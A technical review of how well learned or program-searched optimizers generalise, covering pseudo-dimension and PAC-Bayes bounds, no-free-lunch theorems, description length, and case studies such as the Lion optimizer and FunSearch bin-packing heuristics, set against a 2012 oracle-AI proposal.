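A family with only one setting can still be very complex if the score has enough pieces. Suppose an optimizer for yes-or-no problems gives each problem its own number j and answers with the jth binary digit of its setting r. As r goes from 0 to 1, the jth digit splits the range into 2^j pieces. By choosing the digits of r, we could store the right answer to every training problem, so the pseudo-dimension is infinite, even though the rest of the program could be quite short. Balcan describes such memorising as the extreme case of overfitting in a complex family.

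Because of jumps in performance, testing only a grid of settings can miss the best range, which may lie between two grid points. Gupta and Roughgarden therefore bound the pseudo-dimension of the whole greedy family.

A grid does work for the step size in gradient descent, under some assumptions. Gupta and Roughgarden assume that the functions are smooth and convex, that the starting distance from the minimum is limited, and that every allowed step size reduces this distance by at least a fixed fraction at each step. Two step sizes that are close enough then lead to step counts that differ by at most one. The most steps any run can need, H, is 66 if each step removes at least 10% of the distance and the distance has to shrink a thousandfold. Ignoring constants and logarithms, H³/g² training problems are enough to find a step size that needs at most 1 + g more steps on average than the best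 one. Neural-network training does not satisfy these assumptions because its loss is not convex.

### The general result

*How much data is sufficient to learn high-performing algorithms?* (Balcan, Kingsford and colleagues, 2021) extends the counting argument to many other algorithms. For each problem, the score as a function of the settings is piecewise structured if a limited number of boundaries divide the space of settings into regions, and a simple rule gives the score within each region. In the knapsack example, the boundaries are the breakpoints and the score is constant between them.

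If each problem has at most b boundaries, the pseudo-dimension is at most of the order of

(F + G) ln(F + G) + G ln b.

F measures how many patterns we can get from a fixed collection of the rules inside the regions by varying the settings, and G measures the same for the boundaries. The bound grows only with the logarithm of the number of boundaries, so even an algorithm with millions of pieces per problem can have a useful guarantee. For p settings, flat boundaries, and constant or linear scores within the regions, the bound is on the order of p ln(pb).

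The theorem covers methods for aligning DNA sequences, predicting how RNA folds, clustering data and solving integer programs, among others. Balcan and colleagues also proved that no general bound of this kind can improve on theirs by more than logarithmic factors. In one of their examples, a voting procedure for n voters, each problem has only two boundaries, but the pseudo-dimension grows in proportion to n. The boundaries lie in an n-dimensional space of settings, so the pseudo-dimension can be large when there are many settings, even if each problem has few pieces.

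jacobt's optimizer would also have to choose a suitable method for each problem it met. SATzilla, a program for solving logic puzzles, did this by predicting how long each of seven existing solvers would take and running the one with the shortest predicted time. It won several medals at a 2007 competition. Gupta and Roughgarden show that if a program sorts problems into T types and uses a separate setting for each, its pseudo-dimension is at most T times that of the original family. With a few types, this may be a reasonable price. With as many types as training problems, the program could store a separate setting for each problem, and the guarantee would be worthless.

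### PAC-Bayes guarantees for learned optimizers

Most learned optimizers have no convenient count of pieces. In *PAC-Bayesian Learning of Optimization Algorithms*, Sucker and Ochs (2022) instead applied PAC-Bayes bounds to distributions over an optimizer's settings. They learned two settings of the heavy-ball method, a form of gradient descent that adds part of the previous step to each new one, and tested it on quadratic functions of 50 variables.

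Sucker and Ochs bound the average loss after a fixed number of steps, but only over problems on which the loss ends lower than it started. Without this restriction, a few runs with exploding losses could dominate the average. The user chooses the minimum share of problems on which the loss must fall. Allowing failure on up to 10% of problems made the learned method much faster than the standard settings, which come from a worst-case analysis. Allowing more failures brought no further gain. With 1,000 training problems, the bound gave a good estimate of the measured average loss, though Sucker and Ochs call it "not perfectly tight", and it was looser with fewer training problems.

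*Learning-to-Optimize with PAC-Bayesian Guarantees* (Sucker, Fadili and Ochs, 2024) applied the approach to optimizers that use small neural networks to compute each update, with 250 training problems of each kind.

| Kind of problem | Standard method | Guaranteed average loss after the chosen number of steps |
|---|---|---|
| Quadratic functions of 200 variables | Heavy-ball | Lower than the standard method's |
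| Restoring blurred, noisy images of 46,750 pixels | Nesterov's accelerated gradient descent | Lower |
| Lasso (fitting data with few non-zero coefficients) | FISTA | Lower |
| Training a small neural network to fit a curve | Adam, with a tuned step size | About the same |

The measured results were better than the guarantees. On the neural-network problems, the learned optimizer reached the target loss in about 25 steps, while Adam had not reached it after 200.

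Sucker and colleagues needed only 250 problems to get a guarantee for an optimizer built from neural networks, because they had done most of the training beforehand on separate problems. That earlier training left them with 100 versions of the optimizer, and they used the 250 problems only to choose among these. Picking one of 100 equally weighted candidates takes less than seven bits, so for scores between 0 and 1, the Occam bound would limit the gap to about 0.12. Testing a single finished optimizer on 250 held-out problems would limit it to about 0.08. The guarantee is therefore much like that of an ordinary held-out test, and it would hold even if the earlier training had badly overfitted its own problems.

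The guarantee also covers only the loss after the chosen number of steps, and doesn't ensure that the optimizer will converge. Sucker and colleagues found that training from one fixed starting point, for a fixed number of steps, usually produced optimizers that failed from other starting points, so they varied both the starting point and the number of steps during training.

*A Probabilistic Framework for Learnable Optimization Algorithms* (Ochs and Sucker, 2024) extends the guarantees to any performance measure with fixed limits, such as the share of problems solved. Under that measure, a run whose loss explodes counts as one failure and can't dominate the average. The paper also describes an approach by Martin and colleagues (2025) that doesn't rely on sampling. It trains parts of an algorithm while restricting the whole to algorithms that provably converge at a steady rate on every problem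 in a given class. The guarantee holds even if the training problems are a poor sample of the class, but it doesn't cover problems outside the class.

### When each problem is itself a sample

In the neural-network experiment, each problem consisted of noisy points from a curve. A network can reach a lower loss on those points than the true curve does, but only by fitting the noise. Scoring on the same points would reward fitting the noise.

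In Jonathan Baxter's 2000 model, tasks come from a problem distribution, which Baxter calls the environment, and the learner sees only a sample of each task's data. The training score can therefore be misleading if the training tasks don't represent the environment or if the sampled data don't represent each task.

Suppose an optimizer trains image classifiers on 20 pictures per task, and the classifiers label all of those pictures correctly but only 70% of new pictures from the same tasks. Adding tasks gives a better estimate of how the optimizer does across the environment, but the estimate will stay near 100% as long as the scorer uses the training pictures. More pictures per task would narrow the 30-percentage-point gap. But with only five tasks, we would learn little about how the optimizer does on a sixth, even if each task had a million pictures.

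A scorer can avoid the problem by using fresh pictures from each task. Even ten per task may be enough, because the errors average out across many tasks. The guarantee then depends mainly on the number of tasks, as it does for knapsack problems.

### Other sources of problems and the cost of searching

Like the Occam bound, the guarantees based on sampling don't cover problems from a different source. In 2016, the US Federal Communications Commission used a greedy algorithm in an auction to buy back broadcasting licences. The designers chose its ranking rule by trial and error on artificial problems they thought were representative. Gupta and Roughgarden suggest that their theory justifies this procedure after the fact. But the theory covers only new artificial problems from the same source, and testing on more of them couldn't show whether they resembled the real auction.

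If problems arrive one at a time with no fixed source, there may be no guarantee. Gupta and Roughgarden prove that for some natural families of algorithms, no method of choosing settings can do nearly as well as the best fixed setting on every possible sequence of problems, because an opponent who knows the method can design each new problem to further narrow the range of good settings. They also prove guarantees for problems that include some random variation, which keeps the breakpoints from crowding together.

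The theorems give the number of training problems needed, but not the computing time to find the best setting. For the greedy knapsack family, the search is manageable. With 5,000 training problems of 100 items each, it takes about 25 million runs of the algorithm, one for each range of settings between each problem's own breakpoints.

More settings make this search far harder. The same number of boundaries in a space of ten settings could divide it into about 10^67 regions, although the number of training problems needed would rise only about tenfold or somewhat more. For some infinite families, there may be no procedure that finds the best setting on a sample. The bound still covers whatever setting an incomplete search finds, but that setting may score far below the best one.

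## Why no guarantee covers every problem

All the sampling guarantees so far assume that new problems come from the same source as the training problems. This assumption is needed because no optimizer does well on problems from every source. *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* (Wolpert and Macready, 1997) proved that all optimizers, including random guessing, do equally well on average over all possible problems.

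### The theorem and its assumptions

In this theorem, a problem has a finite number of possible answers, and its scorer gives each answer a value from a finite set. Every way of assigning values to answers counts as a problem. With X answers and Y values there are Y^X problems, and the average weights them equally.

An optimizer tests one answer at a time, receives its value, and can use all earlier results to choose the next one. It has access only to these values, not the scorer's code. It also never tests the same answer twice. This condition matters because *Beyond No Free Lunch* (2009) shows that the theorem can fail for optimizers that repeat tests.

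By the theorem, for any number of tests m and any list of m values, any two optimizers find that list on the same number of problems. Any measure of performance that depends only on the list therefore has the same average across all problems for both optimizers. The result also holds for optimizers that make random choices.

### Three answers and two values

If three answers, A, B and C, can each have a value of 0 or 1, there are eight possible problems. Suppose two optimizers each get two tests. One always tests A and then B. The other tests C first, then A if C's value was 0 or B if it was 1.

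| Values of A, B, C | Fixed order finds | Adaptive order finds |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 0, 1, 0 | 0, 1 | 0, 0 |
| 0, 1, 1 | 0, 1 | 1, 1 |
| 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 0, 1 | 1, 0 | 1, 0 |
| 1, 1, 0 | 1, 1 | 0, 1 |
| 1, 1, 1 | 1, 1 | 1, 1 |

Each optimizer finds each of the four possible lists on exactly two problems. If the score is the best value found, both average 6/8. The adaptive order scores higher on the problem 0, 0, 1 and lower on 0, 1, 0, and the two tie on the other six.

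Adapting doesn't help because the values already seen carry no information about the others. Once the optimizer has tested C, four problems remain possible. A and B each have the value 1 in two of them. Wolpert and Macready's proof extends this step to any number of tests.

The two orders can have different averages when some problems are more likely than others. Suppose the problem (0, 0, 1) has probability 1/4, (0, 1, 0) never occurs, and the other six keep their probability of 1/8. The adaptive order then averages 7/8 and the fixed order 5/8.

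### What follows for a high training score

Suppose we select an optimizer by its training score and then draw the new problems uniformly from all functions, so every assignment of values to answers is equally likely. Every optimizer that makes the same number of tests has the same expected score on the new problems, so a high training score doesn't help predict how well an optimizer will do on them. This holds whatever the program's length, so penalizing length can't change it. In the small example, training on 0, 0, 1 alone would favor the adaptive order, but that order would still average only 6/8 on new problems.

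This doesn't contradict the Occam bound, which limits the gap between training and expected scores when the training problems and the new ones come from the same source. If both were drawn uniformly from all functions, then with enough training problems, all short optimizers would have training scores close to the same average, and none would stand out. If people choose the training problems but the new ones are drawn uniformly, the sources differ and the bound doesn't apply.

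Wolpert and Macready warn that comparing algorithms on a few sample problems is "of limited utility" and that people should be very wary of generalising from the results. They argue that knowing real problems have some structure isn't enough, because the optimizer has to suit that particular structure. jacobt could reply that selecting an optimizer on training problems can fit it to structure that nobody has written down. That is reasonable, but it helps with new problems only if they share the structure.

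They also consider running two optimizers on the same problem for a while and then continuing with one of them. Averaged over all pairs of optimizers, picking the one that has done better so far is no better than picking the other. Nobody would write most of the optimizers in that average, so the result is weak evidence against choosing between two sensible programs by their results. But it shows that such a choice relies on an assumption about the programs as well as the problem.

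The 2012 design differs from the theorem's setting in two ways. First, jacobt penalizes computing steps, and the theorem doesn't cover measures that depend on running time. If two programs make the same tests, the one that uses less computation would score higher, even on uniformly random problems.

Second, jacobt's optimizer can read the scorer's code. This would help little with a typical random function, because the shortest code for it is about as long as a full table of its values. But nobody could write such a table for a problem of substantial size, since even 100-bit answers would require about 10^30 entries. jacobt's scorers are short programs, so the problems in the design are a tiny and unusual fraction of all functions.

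### Sets of problems where the theorem fails

Schumacher, Vose and Whitley proved in 2001 that, for a set of equally likely problems, the theorem holds exactly when the set is closed under permutation. A set is closed if shuffling any problem's values among the answers always gives a problem in the set. The three problems with a single 1 form a closed set. If we remove 1, 0, 0, the set is no longer closed, and the order of testing matters. An optimizer that tests B and C always finds the 1, but one that tests A and B finds it only half the time.

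Igel and Toussaint counted the closed sets in *On Classes of Functions for which No Free Lunch Results Hold*. Shuffling a problem's values among its answers doesn't change how many answers have each value, so a closed set must contain either all the problems with a given count of each value or none of them. With three answers and two values, there are four such groups, which can be combined into 15 non-empty closed sets, out of 255 non-empty sets. With eight answers and two values, their formula gives 511 closed sets out of about 10^77.

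This count is less reassuring than it looks, because nobody picks practical problems by drawing a set at random. Igel and Toussaint's other argument is stronger. In most practical problems, some answers are neighbours, such as two delivery routes that differ by one swap. Suppose moving to a neighbour never changes the score by the largest possible amount. The set of such problems can't be closed, because shuffling the scores could put the best and worst answers next to each other.

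A later paper, *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization*, extends the theorem to problems with unequal probabilities. All optimizers then perform equally on every measure only if any two problems that are shuffles of each other are equally likely. Almost no distribution meets this condition, but even a tiny difference in probability breaks it, and its failure doesn't tell us which optimizer is better or by how much. Igel and Toussaint call the result a possible "Free Appetizer" rather than a free lunch. *Empirical Evaluation of No Free Lunch Violations in Permutation-Based Optimization* (2026) looks for differences in performance on small sets of two-valued functions and reports that some groups of algorithms are more efficient than others.

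### Why typical random problems are easy

Under the theorem, all optimizers have the same average, but that average can be high. In *Optimization Is Easy and Learning Is Hard In the Typical Function* (2000), English pointed out that good values in a typical random function are as common as bad ones and as evenly spread. A million random tests have only about a 0.005% chance of missing all of the best 1 in 100,000 answers. If scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the best of 99 random guesses averages 0.99. English concludes that for the vast majority of functions, no strategy is better than testing many answers as fast as possible.

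An optimizer could therefore score very well on such problems, old and new, just by guessing. But people want powerful optimizers for problems where good answers are rare. Only 4 of the 63 selections in jacobt's subset-sum example are correct, and almost no string of text is a proof of a given theorem.

The extreme case is a needle-in-a-haystack problem, in which one answer scores 1 and all the others score 0. Any optimizer has to test about half the answers to find the needle, on average across all its possible positions. English notes that these functions are among the simplest to describe but the hardest to optimize, apart from constant functions, where there is nothing to find.

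### When simpler problems are more likely

Instead of treating all functions as equally likely, we could give more weight to simple ones. Let K(f) be the length in bits of the shortest program that produces all the values of the function f. This length is the function's Kolmogorov complexity. The universal distribution gives f the probability

P(f) = c × 2^(−K(f)),

where c makes the probabilities add up to 1. Each extra bit halves the probability. Writing programs by coin toss would give roughly the same distribution, so it is a natural choice if all we assume is that some unknown program generated the problem. It suits jacobt's problems better than the uniform distribution does, since each of their scorers is a short program.

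Streeter showed in 2003 that the no-free-lunch result fails under a distribution of this kind. *Free Lunch for Optimisation under the Universal Distribution* (Everitt, Lattimore and Hutter, 2016) gives a simple proof using needle problems. If the needle is the first answer on the list, a short program can describe the problem however long the list is. If the needle is at a typical position among X answers, locating it takes about log₂ X bits. The two problems are shuffles of each other, but the first is more likely because its description is shorter. An optimizer can therefore gain by testing easily described answers first.

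Everitt and colleagues also prove that the gain is limited. There are X needle problems, and a typical one has a probability of roughly a constant divided by X, so together they keep at least some fixed share of the total probability however large X becomes. If all positions are equally likely, finding the needle takes (X + 1)/2 tests on average. The expected number of tests needed to find the best answer therefore grows in proportion to X for any optimizer.

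They caution that the constant may be very small and that optimizers may still differ substantially. jacobt's scoring rule also limits the effect, because an optimizer loses at most one point on any problem. If needle problems were 1% of the total, failing on all of them would lower its average by at most 0.01.

The result still shows that a simple problem can be very hard to solve. Everitt and colleagues contrast this with prediction, where methods that favor simple explanations are, in a certain sense, optimal. An optimizer has to use tests to learn the pattern, and the values it receives may contain no clue to the best answer. jacobt's optimizer could also read the scorer's code, which would reveal the best answer if the scorer compared each proposed answer with a stored number. Reading the code would help much less if the scorer scrambled the proposed answer before comparing it, as a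 password check does.

### Evidence that real data are simple

Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) argue in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that the uniform distribution is badly wrong for real data. They discuss the prediction version of the theorem, in which every learner averages 50% accuracy on unseen examples over all possible yes-or-no labelings. Nearly all of those labelings are incompressible. But when the researchers used trained networks to compress the labels of real image and table datasets, most of the labels shrank well below the size random labels would need.

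They also found that neural networks are biased towards simple patterns, even on kinds of data the networks weren't designed for. They turned tables of data, on subjects such as airline delays, into images and trained image-recognition networks on them. The networks predicted well, although neighbouring pixels were unrelated. A bound based on the networks' compressed size accounted for most of their performance.

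In another experiment, GPT-3, an OpenAI language model released in 2020, assigned probabilities to number sequences generated from short arithmetic formulas. The probability fell exponentially as the shortest formula for the sequence grew longer. Even untrained versions of GPT-2, with random weights, produced simple, repetitive sequences more often than chance.

This is good evidence against treating all datasets as equally likely, and it gives jacobt some reason to expect different problems to have something in common. However, people tend to collect data where they expect to find a pattern, so these datasets may be simpler than unsolved problems. The experiments also concern prediction, and the needle problems show that simplicity is not enough for search, because an optimizer needs structure that leads it towards good answers, such as similar answers having similar scores.

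### The objection under the 2012 post

A reader commenting on *Yet another safe oracle AI proposal* objected that no optimizer can keep doing better on every set of problems as it gets more running time. The reader allowed that somebody might still build an optimizer for all practical problems.

jacobt replied that the system was "specialized for real-world practical problems, which should be good enough". This answers the objection, since the theorem doesn't rule out an optimizer that does well on one kind of problem at the expense of others that nobody cares about. Schedulers and route planners already work this way.

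But in the reply, jacobt gives up the idea that a short program with a high score will do well on "completely new" problems of any kind. The claim now depends on a distribution of practical problems that jacobt never describes. The training problems must also be a fair sample of that distribution, because a length penalty can't make up for a poor sample.

jacobt's other argument, that varied training problems reward only very general techniques, runs into the theorem too, because no technique beats others on average over all problems. A technique that scores well on proofs, schedules and protein structures must exploit something that those problems share, or else contain a separate method for each. Even in the first case, we'd still need a reason to think that the next kind of problem shares it too.

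### How description length depends on the language

Kolmogorov complexity and jacobt's length penalty both require a choice of programming language. In principle, the choice makes only a limited difference. A universal language is one that can express any computation, so we can write an interpreter in it for any other language. If K₁ and K₂ are the lengths of the shortest programs for the same task in two universal languages, then

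K₁ ≤ K₂ + c,

where c is the length of an interpreter for the second language, written in the first. The same holds in the other direction with another interpreter. Neither interpreter depends on the task, so the two lengths never differ by more than a constant. Theorists call this invariance.

English describes the choice of language as insignificant for large programs, but for small programs the constant can be larger than the program. Suppose the interpreter takes 10,000 bytes (80,000 bits), ten times the length of the 1,000-byte optimizer in the earlier examples. With 10,000 training problems and jacobt's penalty counted in bits, that difference would change an optimizer's grade by 0.8. Two people who used different languages could rank the same optimizers in opposite orders, and they couldn't use invariance to decide who was right.

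If we could choose the language after seeing the training problems, we could also give a memorising program a very short name. Suppose there are 10,000 training problems and a table of their answers takes a million bits. We could define a language where the single bit 1 means "look up the problem in this table" and 0 means "run the Python program that follows". This language can express everything Python can, and ordinary programs are only one bit longer, but the memorising program is now just one bit long. With 95% confidence, the Occam formula would give it a gap of at most 0.014, even if it scored nearly 1 on the training problems and nearly 0 on new ones.

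The bound requires the language to be fixed before anyone sees the sample, so this example doesn't contradict it. If we had fixed the language first, the table would have been a guess about problems nobody had drawn yet. It could still have scored well on the sample by covering much of the problem distribution, but then it would probably have scored well on new problems too.

If we fill in the table after seeing the sample, we are choosing among all the tables a million bits could hold, so we should count those million bits in the program's length. The formula then gives a limit of about 5.9 on a gap that can't exceed 1, which guarantees nothing. We can still choose a language after seeing the sample if we pick it from a list we made beforehand and count the choice in the program's length. With 1,024 languages on the list, this adds 10 bits to every program.

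## Whether simplicity itself helps

The Occam bound is tighter for short programs only because there are few of them, so we can't use it to predict whether a short optimizer will do better on new problems than a long one with the same training score. Experiments can help answer that question, but we first have to define simplicity.

A program can be simple because it has short code, few adjustable numbers or simple behaviour, and it may be simple in one of these ways but not the others. The optimizer in an earlier example reads its answers off the digits of one setting. Its code is short and that setting is its only adjustable number, yet it can reproduce any list of answers. But a program with hundreds of lines may behave in a way that one sentence can describe.

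jacobt's penalty counts only the length of the code. Suppose we add a hundred statements to an optimizer that compute things it never uses. Its grade falls, but apart from running a little more slowly, it does exactly what it did before on every problem, old or new. So shortening a finished program without changing its behaviour can't make it generalise better. A length penalty can help only by changing which program the search selects, and only if the shorter programs among the high scorers tend to behave in ways that carry over.

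### The search that produced Lion

The closest experiment to the 2012 design is a program search at Google. In *Symbolic Discovery of Optimization Algorithms*, Chen, Liang and colleagues (2023) looked for a better rule for training neural networks. They started from AdamW, the version of Adam that most people use for large networks, which also shrinks every weight slightly at each step.

Each candidate program was a list of statements built from about 45 mathematical functions. The search kept a population of 1,000 programs. In each cycle it drew two at random, copied the better one, and inserted, deleted or altered one statement in the copy. The copy replaced the oldest program in the population. One search generated 200,000 to 300,000 programs but had to test only 20,000 to 30,000, because most of the others did the same thing as a program it had already tested. Starting the search from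 AdamW mattered a great deal. When the researchers instead tested over 2 million random programs on a problem that took little compute, the best was still much worse than AdamW.

The training problems were small enough to finish within 20 minutes on one chip. In one, the candidate trained a three-layer image classifier on a tenth of ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, with pictures shrunk to 64 by 64 pixels. The problems the researchers cared about could be more than 10,000 times larger.

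To see whether progress carried over, programs from the search were tested on a problem about 500 times larger than the training problems. In two plotted runs, the training score kept rising while the result on the larger problem peaked and then got worse. The peak came about 15% of the way through one search and about 90% of the way through the other. Of 50 runs, half peaked early, and a long tail peaked much later. Runs that peaked later tended to find optimizers that did better on the larger problem.

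Chen and colleagues call this meta-overfitting. It is only partly the statistical overfitting that the Occam bound limits, because the larger problem came from a different source than the sample problems. A program could exploit something true of all small networks and still fail on big ones.

The search had no length penalty, and by the end of five searches, about 70% of the statements had no effect on the output. Removing them cut the programs to about a third of their length on average. Researchers in genetic programming, which evolves programs by mutation and selection, call this growth bloat. The useless statements can't have caused the overfitting, since they changed nothing. Testing whether program size and overfitting are related would require tracking the length of the working statements alone and comparing it with the losses on larger problems, which Chen and colleagues don't do.

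### What the simplification changed

After the searches, the researchers tested promising programs on a problem 10 times larger than the training problem, and those that beat the baseline went on to one 100 times larger. Only then did they simplify. The raw program behind Lion, their final optimizer, had 21 statements. Automatic removal of redundant ones left 12, and further simplification, partly by hand, reduced these to six. For a weight w with gradient g and a running average m of past gradients, Lion computes

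u = 0.9m + 0.1g

change in w = −s × (sign(u) + λw)

new m = 0.99m + 0.01g.

Here, s is the learning rate, and λ sets how strongly the weights shrink. The sign function returns only +1 or −1, so apart from the shrinking, every weight moves by the same amount.

Chen and colleagues call it "our intuition" that simpler programs are more likely to generalise. They removed two functions, an arcsine and a limit on the gradient's size, because results got no worse without them, but they don't claim that results improved. Another statement, a hyperbolic cosine, had no effect because the program overwrote its result before using it.

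One simplification did change the program's behaviour. The raw program updated its running average in two statements, with constants of 0.9 and about 1.109. Multiplied together, these keep about 99.8% of the old average at each step. Lion keeps 99%, which shortens the average's memory from roughly 560 steps to 100. Because the two programs differ in memory as well as length, comparing them directly would not isolate the effect of length. The researchers also used larger problems to choose among programs, so we can't tell how much of Lion's success, if any, comes from its being short.

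Their other tests give some evidence that shorter is not always better. They compared an even shorter rule, which uses a single running average and the sign function, with other optimizers on two image classifiers.

| Optimizer | ImageNet accuracy, smaller classifier | ImageNet accuracy, larger classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Lion | 79.46% | 80.77% |
| AdamW | 78.89% | 80.12% |
| Shorter rule, keeping 90% of the average | 78.23% | 79.54% |
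| Shorter rule, keeping 99% of the average | 78.19% | 79.90% |
| PowerSign | 77.36% | 78.95% |
| AddSign | 77.37% | 78.50% |

PowerSign and AddSign came from an earlier automated search. According to Chen and colleagues, searches of that kind often limit the size of the formulas, which keeps the search manageable but can exclude good optimizers. Here, both rules did worse than AdamW, but their size may not be the reason, because the earlier search also used different building blocks.

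### Lion in later tests

Lion worked well on problems far larger than those in the search that found it. Celo2, a small neural network developed without a length penalty, also worked well on problems much larger than those it was trained on, so an optimizer doesn't need short code to do this.

Lion's advantage over AdamW is less clear. In the original tests it raised ImageNet accuracy by up to 2 percentage points, but on the largest text dataset, language models predicted the next token equally well with either optimizer. *Pre-Training LLMs on a budget* (2025) describes an independent 2023 comparison of AdamW, Lion and a third optimizer, Sophia, on two small language models. The three performed about equally well, except on a few tasks where AdamW did much better.

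Lion also needs careful tuning. *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them* (2025) reports that, with good settings, Lion reached a loss of 3.268 on a 520-million-parameter language model. Doubling the learning rate raised the loss only to 3.283, but doubling the rate again raised the loss to 7.817. Increasing the 0.9 in Lion's first formula to 0.98 had a similar effect. These settings add very little to the program's length, but a wrong value can ruin the result.

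*Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (2025) tuned every optimizer and found that AdEMAMix and MARS performed best. Both have longer update rules than Lion. AdEMAMix adds a second, slower average of past gradients to Adam's, and MARS adds a correction that makes the gradients less noisy. In the survey *Navigating LLM Valley*, Ranganath (2026) still treats AdamW as the reference optimizer for large language models and warns that reported gains over it may shrink when researchers tune both optimizers fairly or train larger models.

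### Formulas, networks and code from a language model

Chen and colleagues suggested that optimizers written as formulas generalise better than neural networks. Goldie, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Should We Meta-Learn Reinforcement Learning Algorithms?*, put this to the test in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards by trial and error. They took several parts of the training process that a learned rule can replace, such as the optimizer or a term in the loss, and produced rules for each in up to five ways:

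- They trained a neural network, usually by evolution.
- They trained a second network of the same size to copy its outputs.
- They did the same with a smaller network, whose layers were half as wide.
- They searched for a formula that copied the network's outputs.
- They asked a language model, OpenAI's o3-mini, to propose code, starting from a known algorithm.

They did not evolve formulas directly, the way the Lion search had, because testing each candidate would have required simulations that take a lot of computation. Training used either a simulated four-legged robot or a set of simple arcade games. They then tested the rules in new environments, such as other robots and a survival game.

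| Learned rule | Formula copied from the network | Code from the language model |
|---|---|---|
| Term in the loss | About as good as the network, sometimes slightly better on unseen environments | Worst in training, best on unseen environments |
| Optimizer with 8 inputs | Struggled | Best in training and on unseen environments |
| Optimizer with many more inputs | Failed | Failed |
| The same, with a memory of earlier steps | Not tried | Better than the network on unseen environments |

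Goldie and colleagues conclude that turning a learned rule into a formula is unlikely to improve its performance. The formulas failed mainly because the search could not handle many inputs, so a better search might do better. The researchers' software could choose among the formulas it found by combining accuracy with low complexity, much as jacobt's rule does. They consistently got better results by ignoring complexity and taking the formula that copied the network most accurately. This is probably the most direct test here of a complexity penalty. Unlike in jacobt's setting, though, accuracy meant similarity to an existing network rather than success at solving problems.

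The language model's code is weaker evidence for simplicity than it looks. For the optimizer with a memory, the neural network had overfitted the training games, while the language model proposed a program very close to Adam, and that program did better elsewhere. People have used Adam on a huge range of problems for years and would have dropped it if it had worked on only a few, so a program close to it benefits from all that testing, whatever its length. The researchers also tuned the known algorithm's settings separately for each test environment and passed them on to the language model's versions, which gave these a further advantage.

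Copying a rule into another network of the same size sometimes improved results on unseen environments too. Goldie and colleagues suggest that the copying smooths out quirks of the original. The gain can't come from having fewer parameters, since the number stays the same. Halving the width of the layers led to larger losses and smaller gains. These comparisons use a single training run for each rule, so the smaller differences may be due to chance.

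### Long code with simple behaviour

The clearest examples showing that short code and simple behaviour do not always go together are in bin packing, the task of fitting items of different sizes into as few bins of fixed capacity as possible. In the online version, items arrive one at a time and the program must place each before seeing the next. A long-established rule called Best Fit puts each item into the fullest bin that has room for it. Such rules are usually called heuristics, but they are optimizers in the sense used here.

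In 2023, researchers at Google DeepMind reported that their system FunSearch had found better rules for choosing a bin. A language model writes new versions of a function that ranks the bins, another program scores them on sample problems, and the best versions go back to the language model as examples. One of the resulting functions, FS1, is a list of 11 conditions evolved on 20 problems with item sizes spread evenly between 20 and 100. Another, FSW, is only a few lines of arithmetic, evolved on five problems whose item sizes followed a Weibull distribution, a bell-like curve common in models of scheduling.

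FS1 and FSW both do well on new problems from their own sources. FS1 uses 2.5% to 5.3% more bins than a simple lower bound, compared with 4.9% to 6.1% for Best Fit. FSW uses 0.4% to 3.7% more, compared with 4.0% to 4.6% for Best Fit. In *Beyond the Hype*, Sim, Renau and Hart (2025) then tested five evolved and five handwritten heuristics on 6,064 problems from 12 other collections.

| Heuristic | Code | Rank out of 10 | Average excess over the lower bound |
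|---|---|---|---|
| Best Fit | One short rule | 1 | 5.85% |
| FS1 | Long list of conditions | 2 | Slightly more than Best Fit |
| FSW | A few lines of arithmetic | 10 | 113.21% |

FSW came last on every collection, including one whose sizes also followed a Weibull distribution but with different parameters. The long program generalised far better than the short one.

*An In-depth Study of LLM Contributions to the Bin Packing Problem* (Herrmann and Pallez, 2025) worked out what the two programs do. FS1's list reduces to a simple rule. It puts the item in the tightest-fitting bin if that would leave at most 7 units free. Otherwise, it uses the first bin that would have more than 21 units left. About half the conditions in the list never affect the outcome. The rule works because no item is smaller than 20 units, so a bin with 15 units left, for example, can never take another item and that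 space is wasted. The rule helps only if many more items are coming. With fewer than 90 items, FS1 did worse than Best Fit.

FSW's short code was much harder to understand. Its last step subtracts the neighbouring bin's score from each bin's score, and Herrmann and Pallez had to run experiments to find out what this does. Roughly, FSW puts an item in a bin that it fits exactly. If there is none, it uses the emptiest bin, as long as that would leave more than about 20 units free, and otherwise opens a new bin. The number 20 does not appear in the code.

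The two programs therefore use much the same idea, which Herrmann and Pallez turned into a family of heuristics with two thresholds, one for a tight fit and one for enough space left over. With the best thresholds, the family beat FS1 by 0.71% and FSW by 0.12% on those programs' own kinds of problems, and it beat all the other heuristics on further distributions. However, they chose new thresholds for every distribution. This is good evidence that a simple idea can be useful on many distributions, but no single program with fixed thresholds achieved these results.

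*Evolution of Heuristics* (2024) produced two heuristics, both evolved on Weibull problems. EoC has a short formula with two constants, and EoH has longer code with four. EoH did better in the original tests, but Sim and colleagues found that the shorter EoC generally did better across their collections. EoC ranked fourth overall, but FSW, whose code is about as long as EoC's, ranked last. Next Fit, a handwritten rule that keeps only one bin open at a time, is about as simple as a packing rule can be, and it ranked ninth.

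### Fewer adjustable numbers

Sim and colleagues also retuned the constants in the evolved programs, using five new problems from each program's own source. FS1 has 20 constants, and tuning made it worse. On four sets of problems like those it evolved on, its excess rose from 2.5–5.3% to 5.2–6.1%, about the same as Best Fit's. FS2, another FunSearch program from the same source, has only two constants, and its results hardly changed.

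We would expect this if having more adjustable numbers made it easier to overfit five problems. But the tuning program had 5,000 trials for each optimizer, and it is much harder to find good values for 20 constants than for two. FS1's new constants may therefore have been poor even on the five problems used for tuning. We could tell which explanation is right from the tuned programs' training scores.

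### What jacobt's penalty would have chosen

We estimate that jacobt's grading rule would have selected Best Fit over FSW. Suppose the score on a problem is the lower bound on the number of bins divided by the number used. On Weibull problems with 5,000 items, FSW then averages about 0.993 and Best Fit about 0.960, so FSW leads by only about 0.16 points in total over the five training problems. The rule subtracts 0.1 points per unit of compressed length, so this lead offsets fewer than two extra units of code, whether the unit is a bit or a byte. FSW's code is longer than Best Fit's by much more than that.

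Best Fit would have been a good choice for the wider set of problems, but the rule would have selected First Fit, which is even shorter. First Fit puts each item into the first bin with room, so its ranking function can return the same number for every bin. Best Fit's lead over First Fit is about 0.015 points in total, less than the penalty for one unit of code. With five problems, the penalty outweighs almost any difference in performance between these programs.

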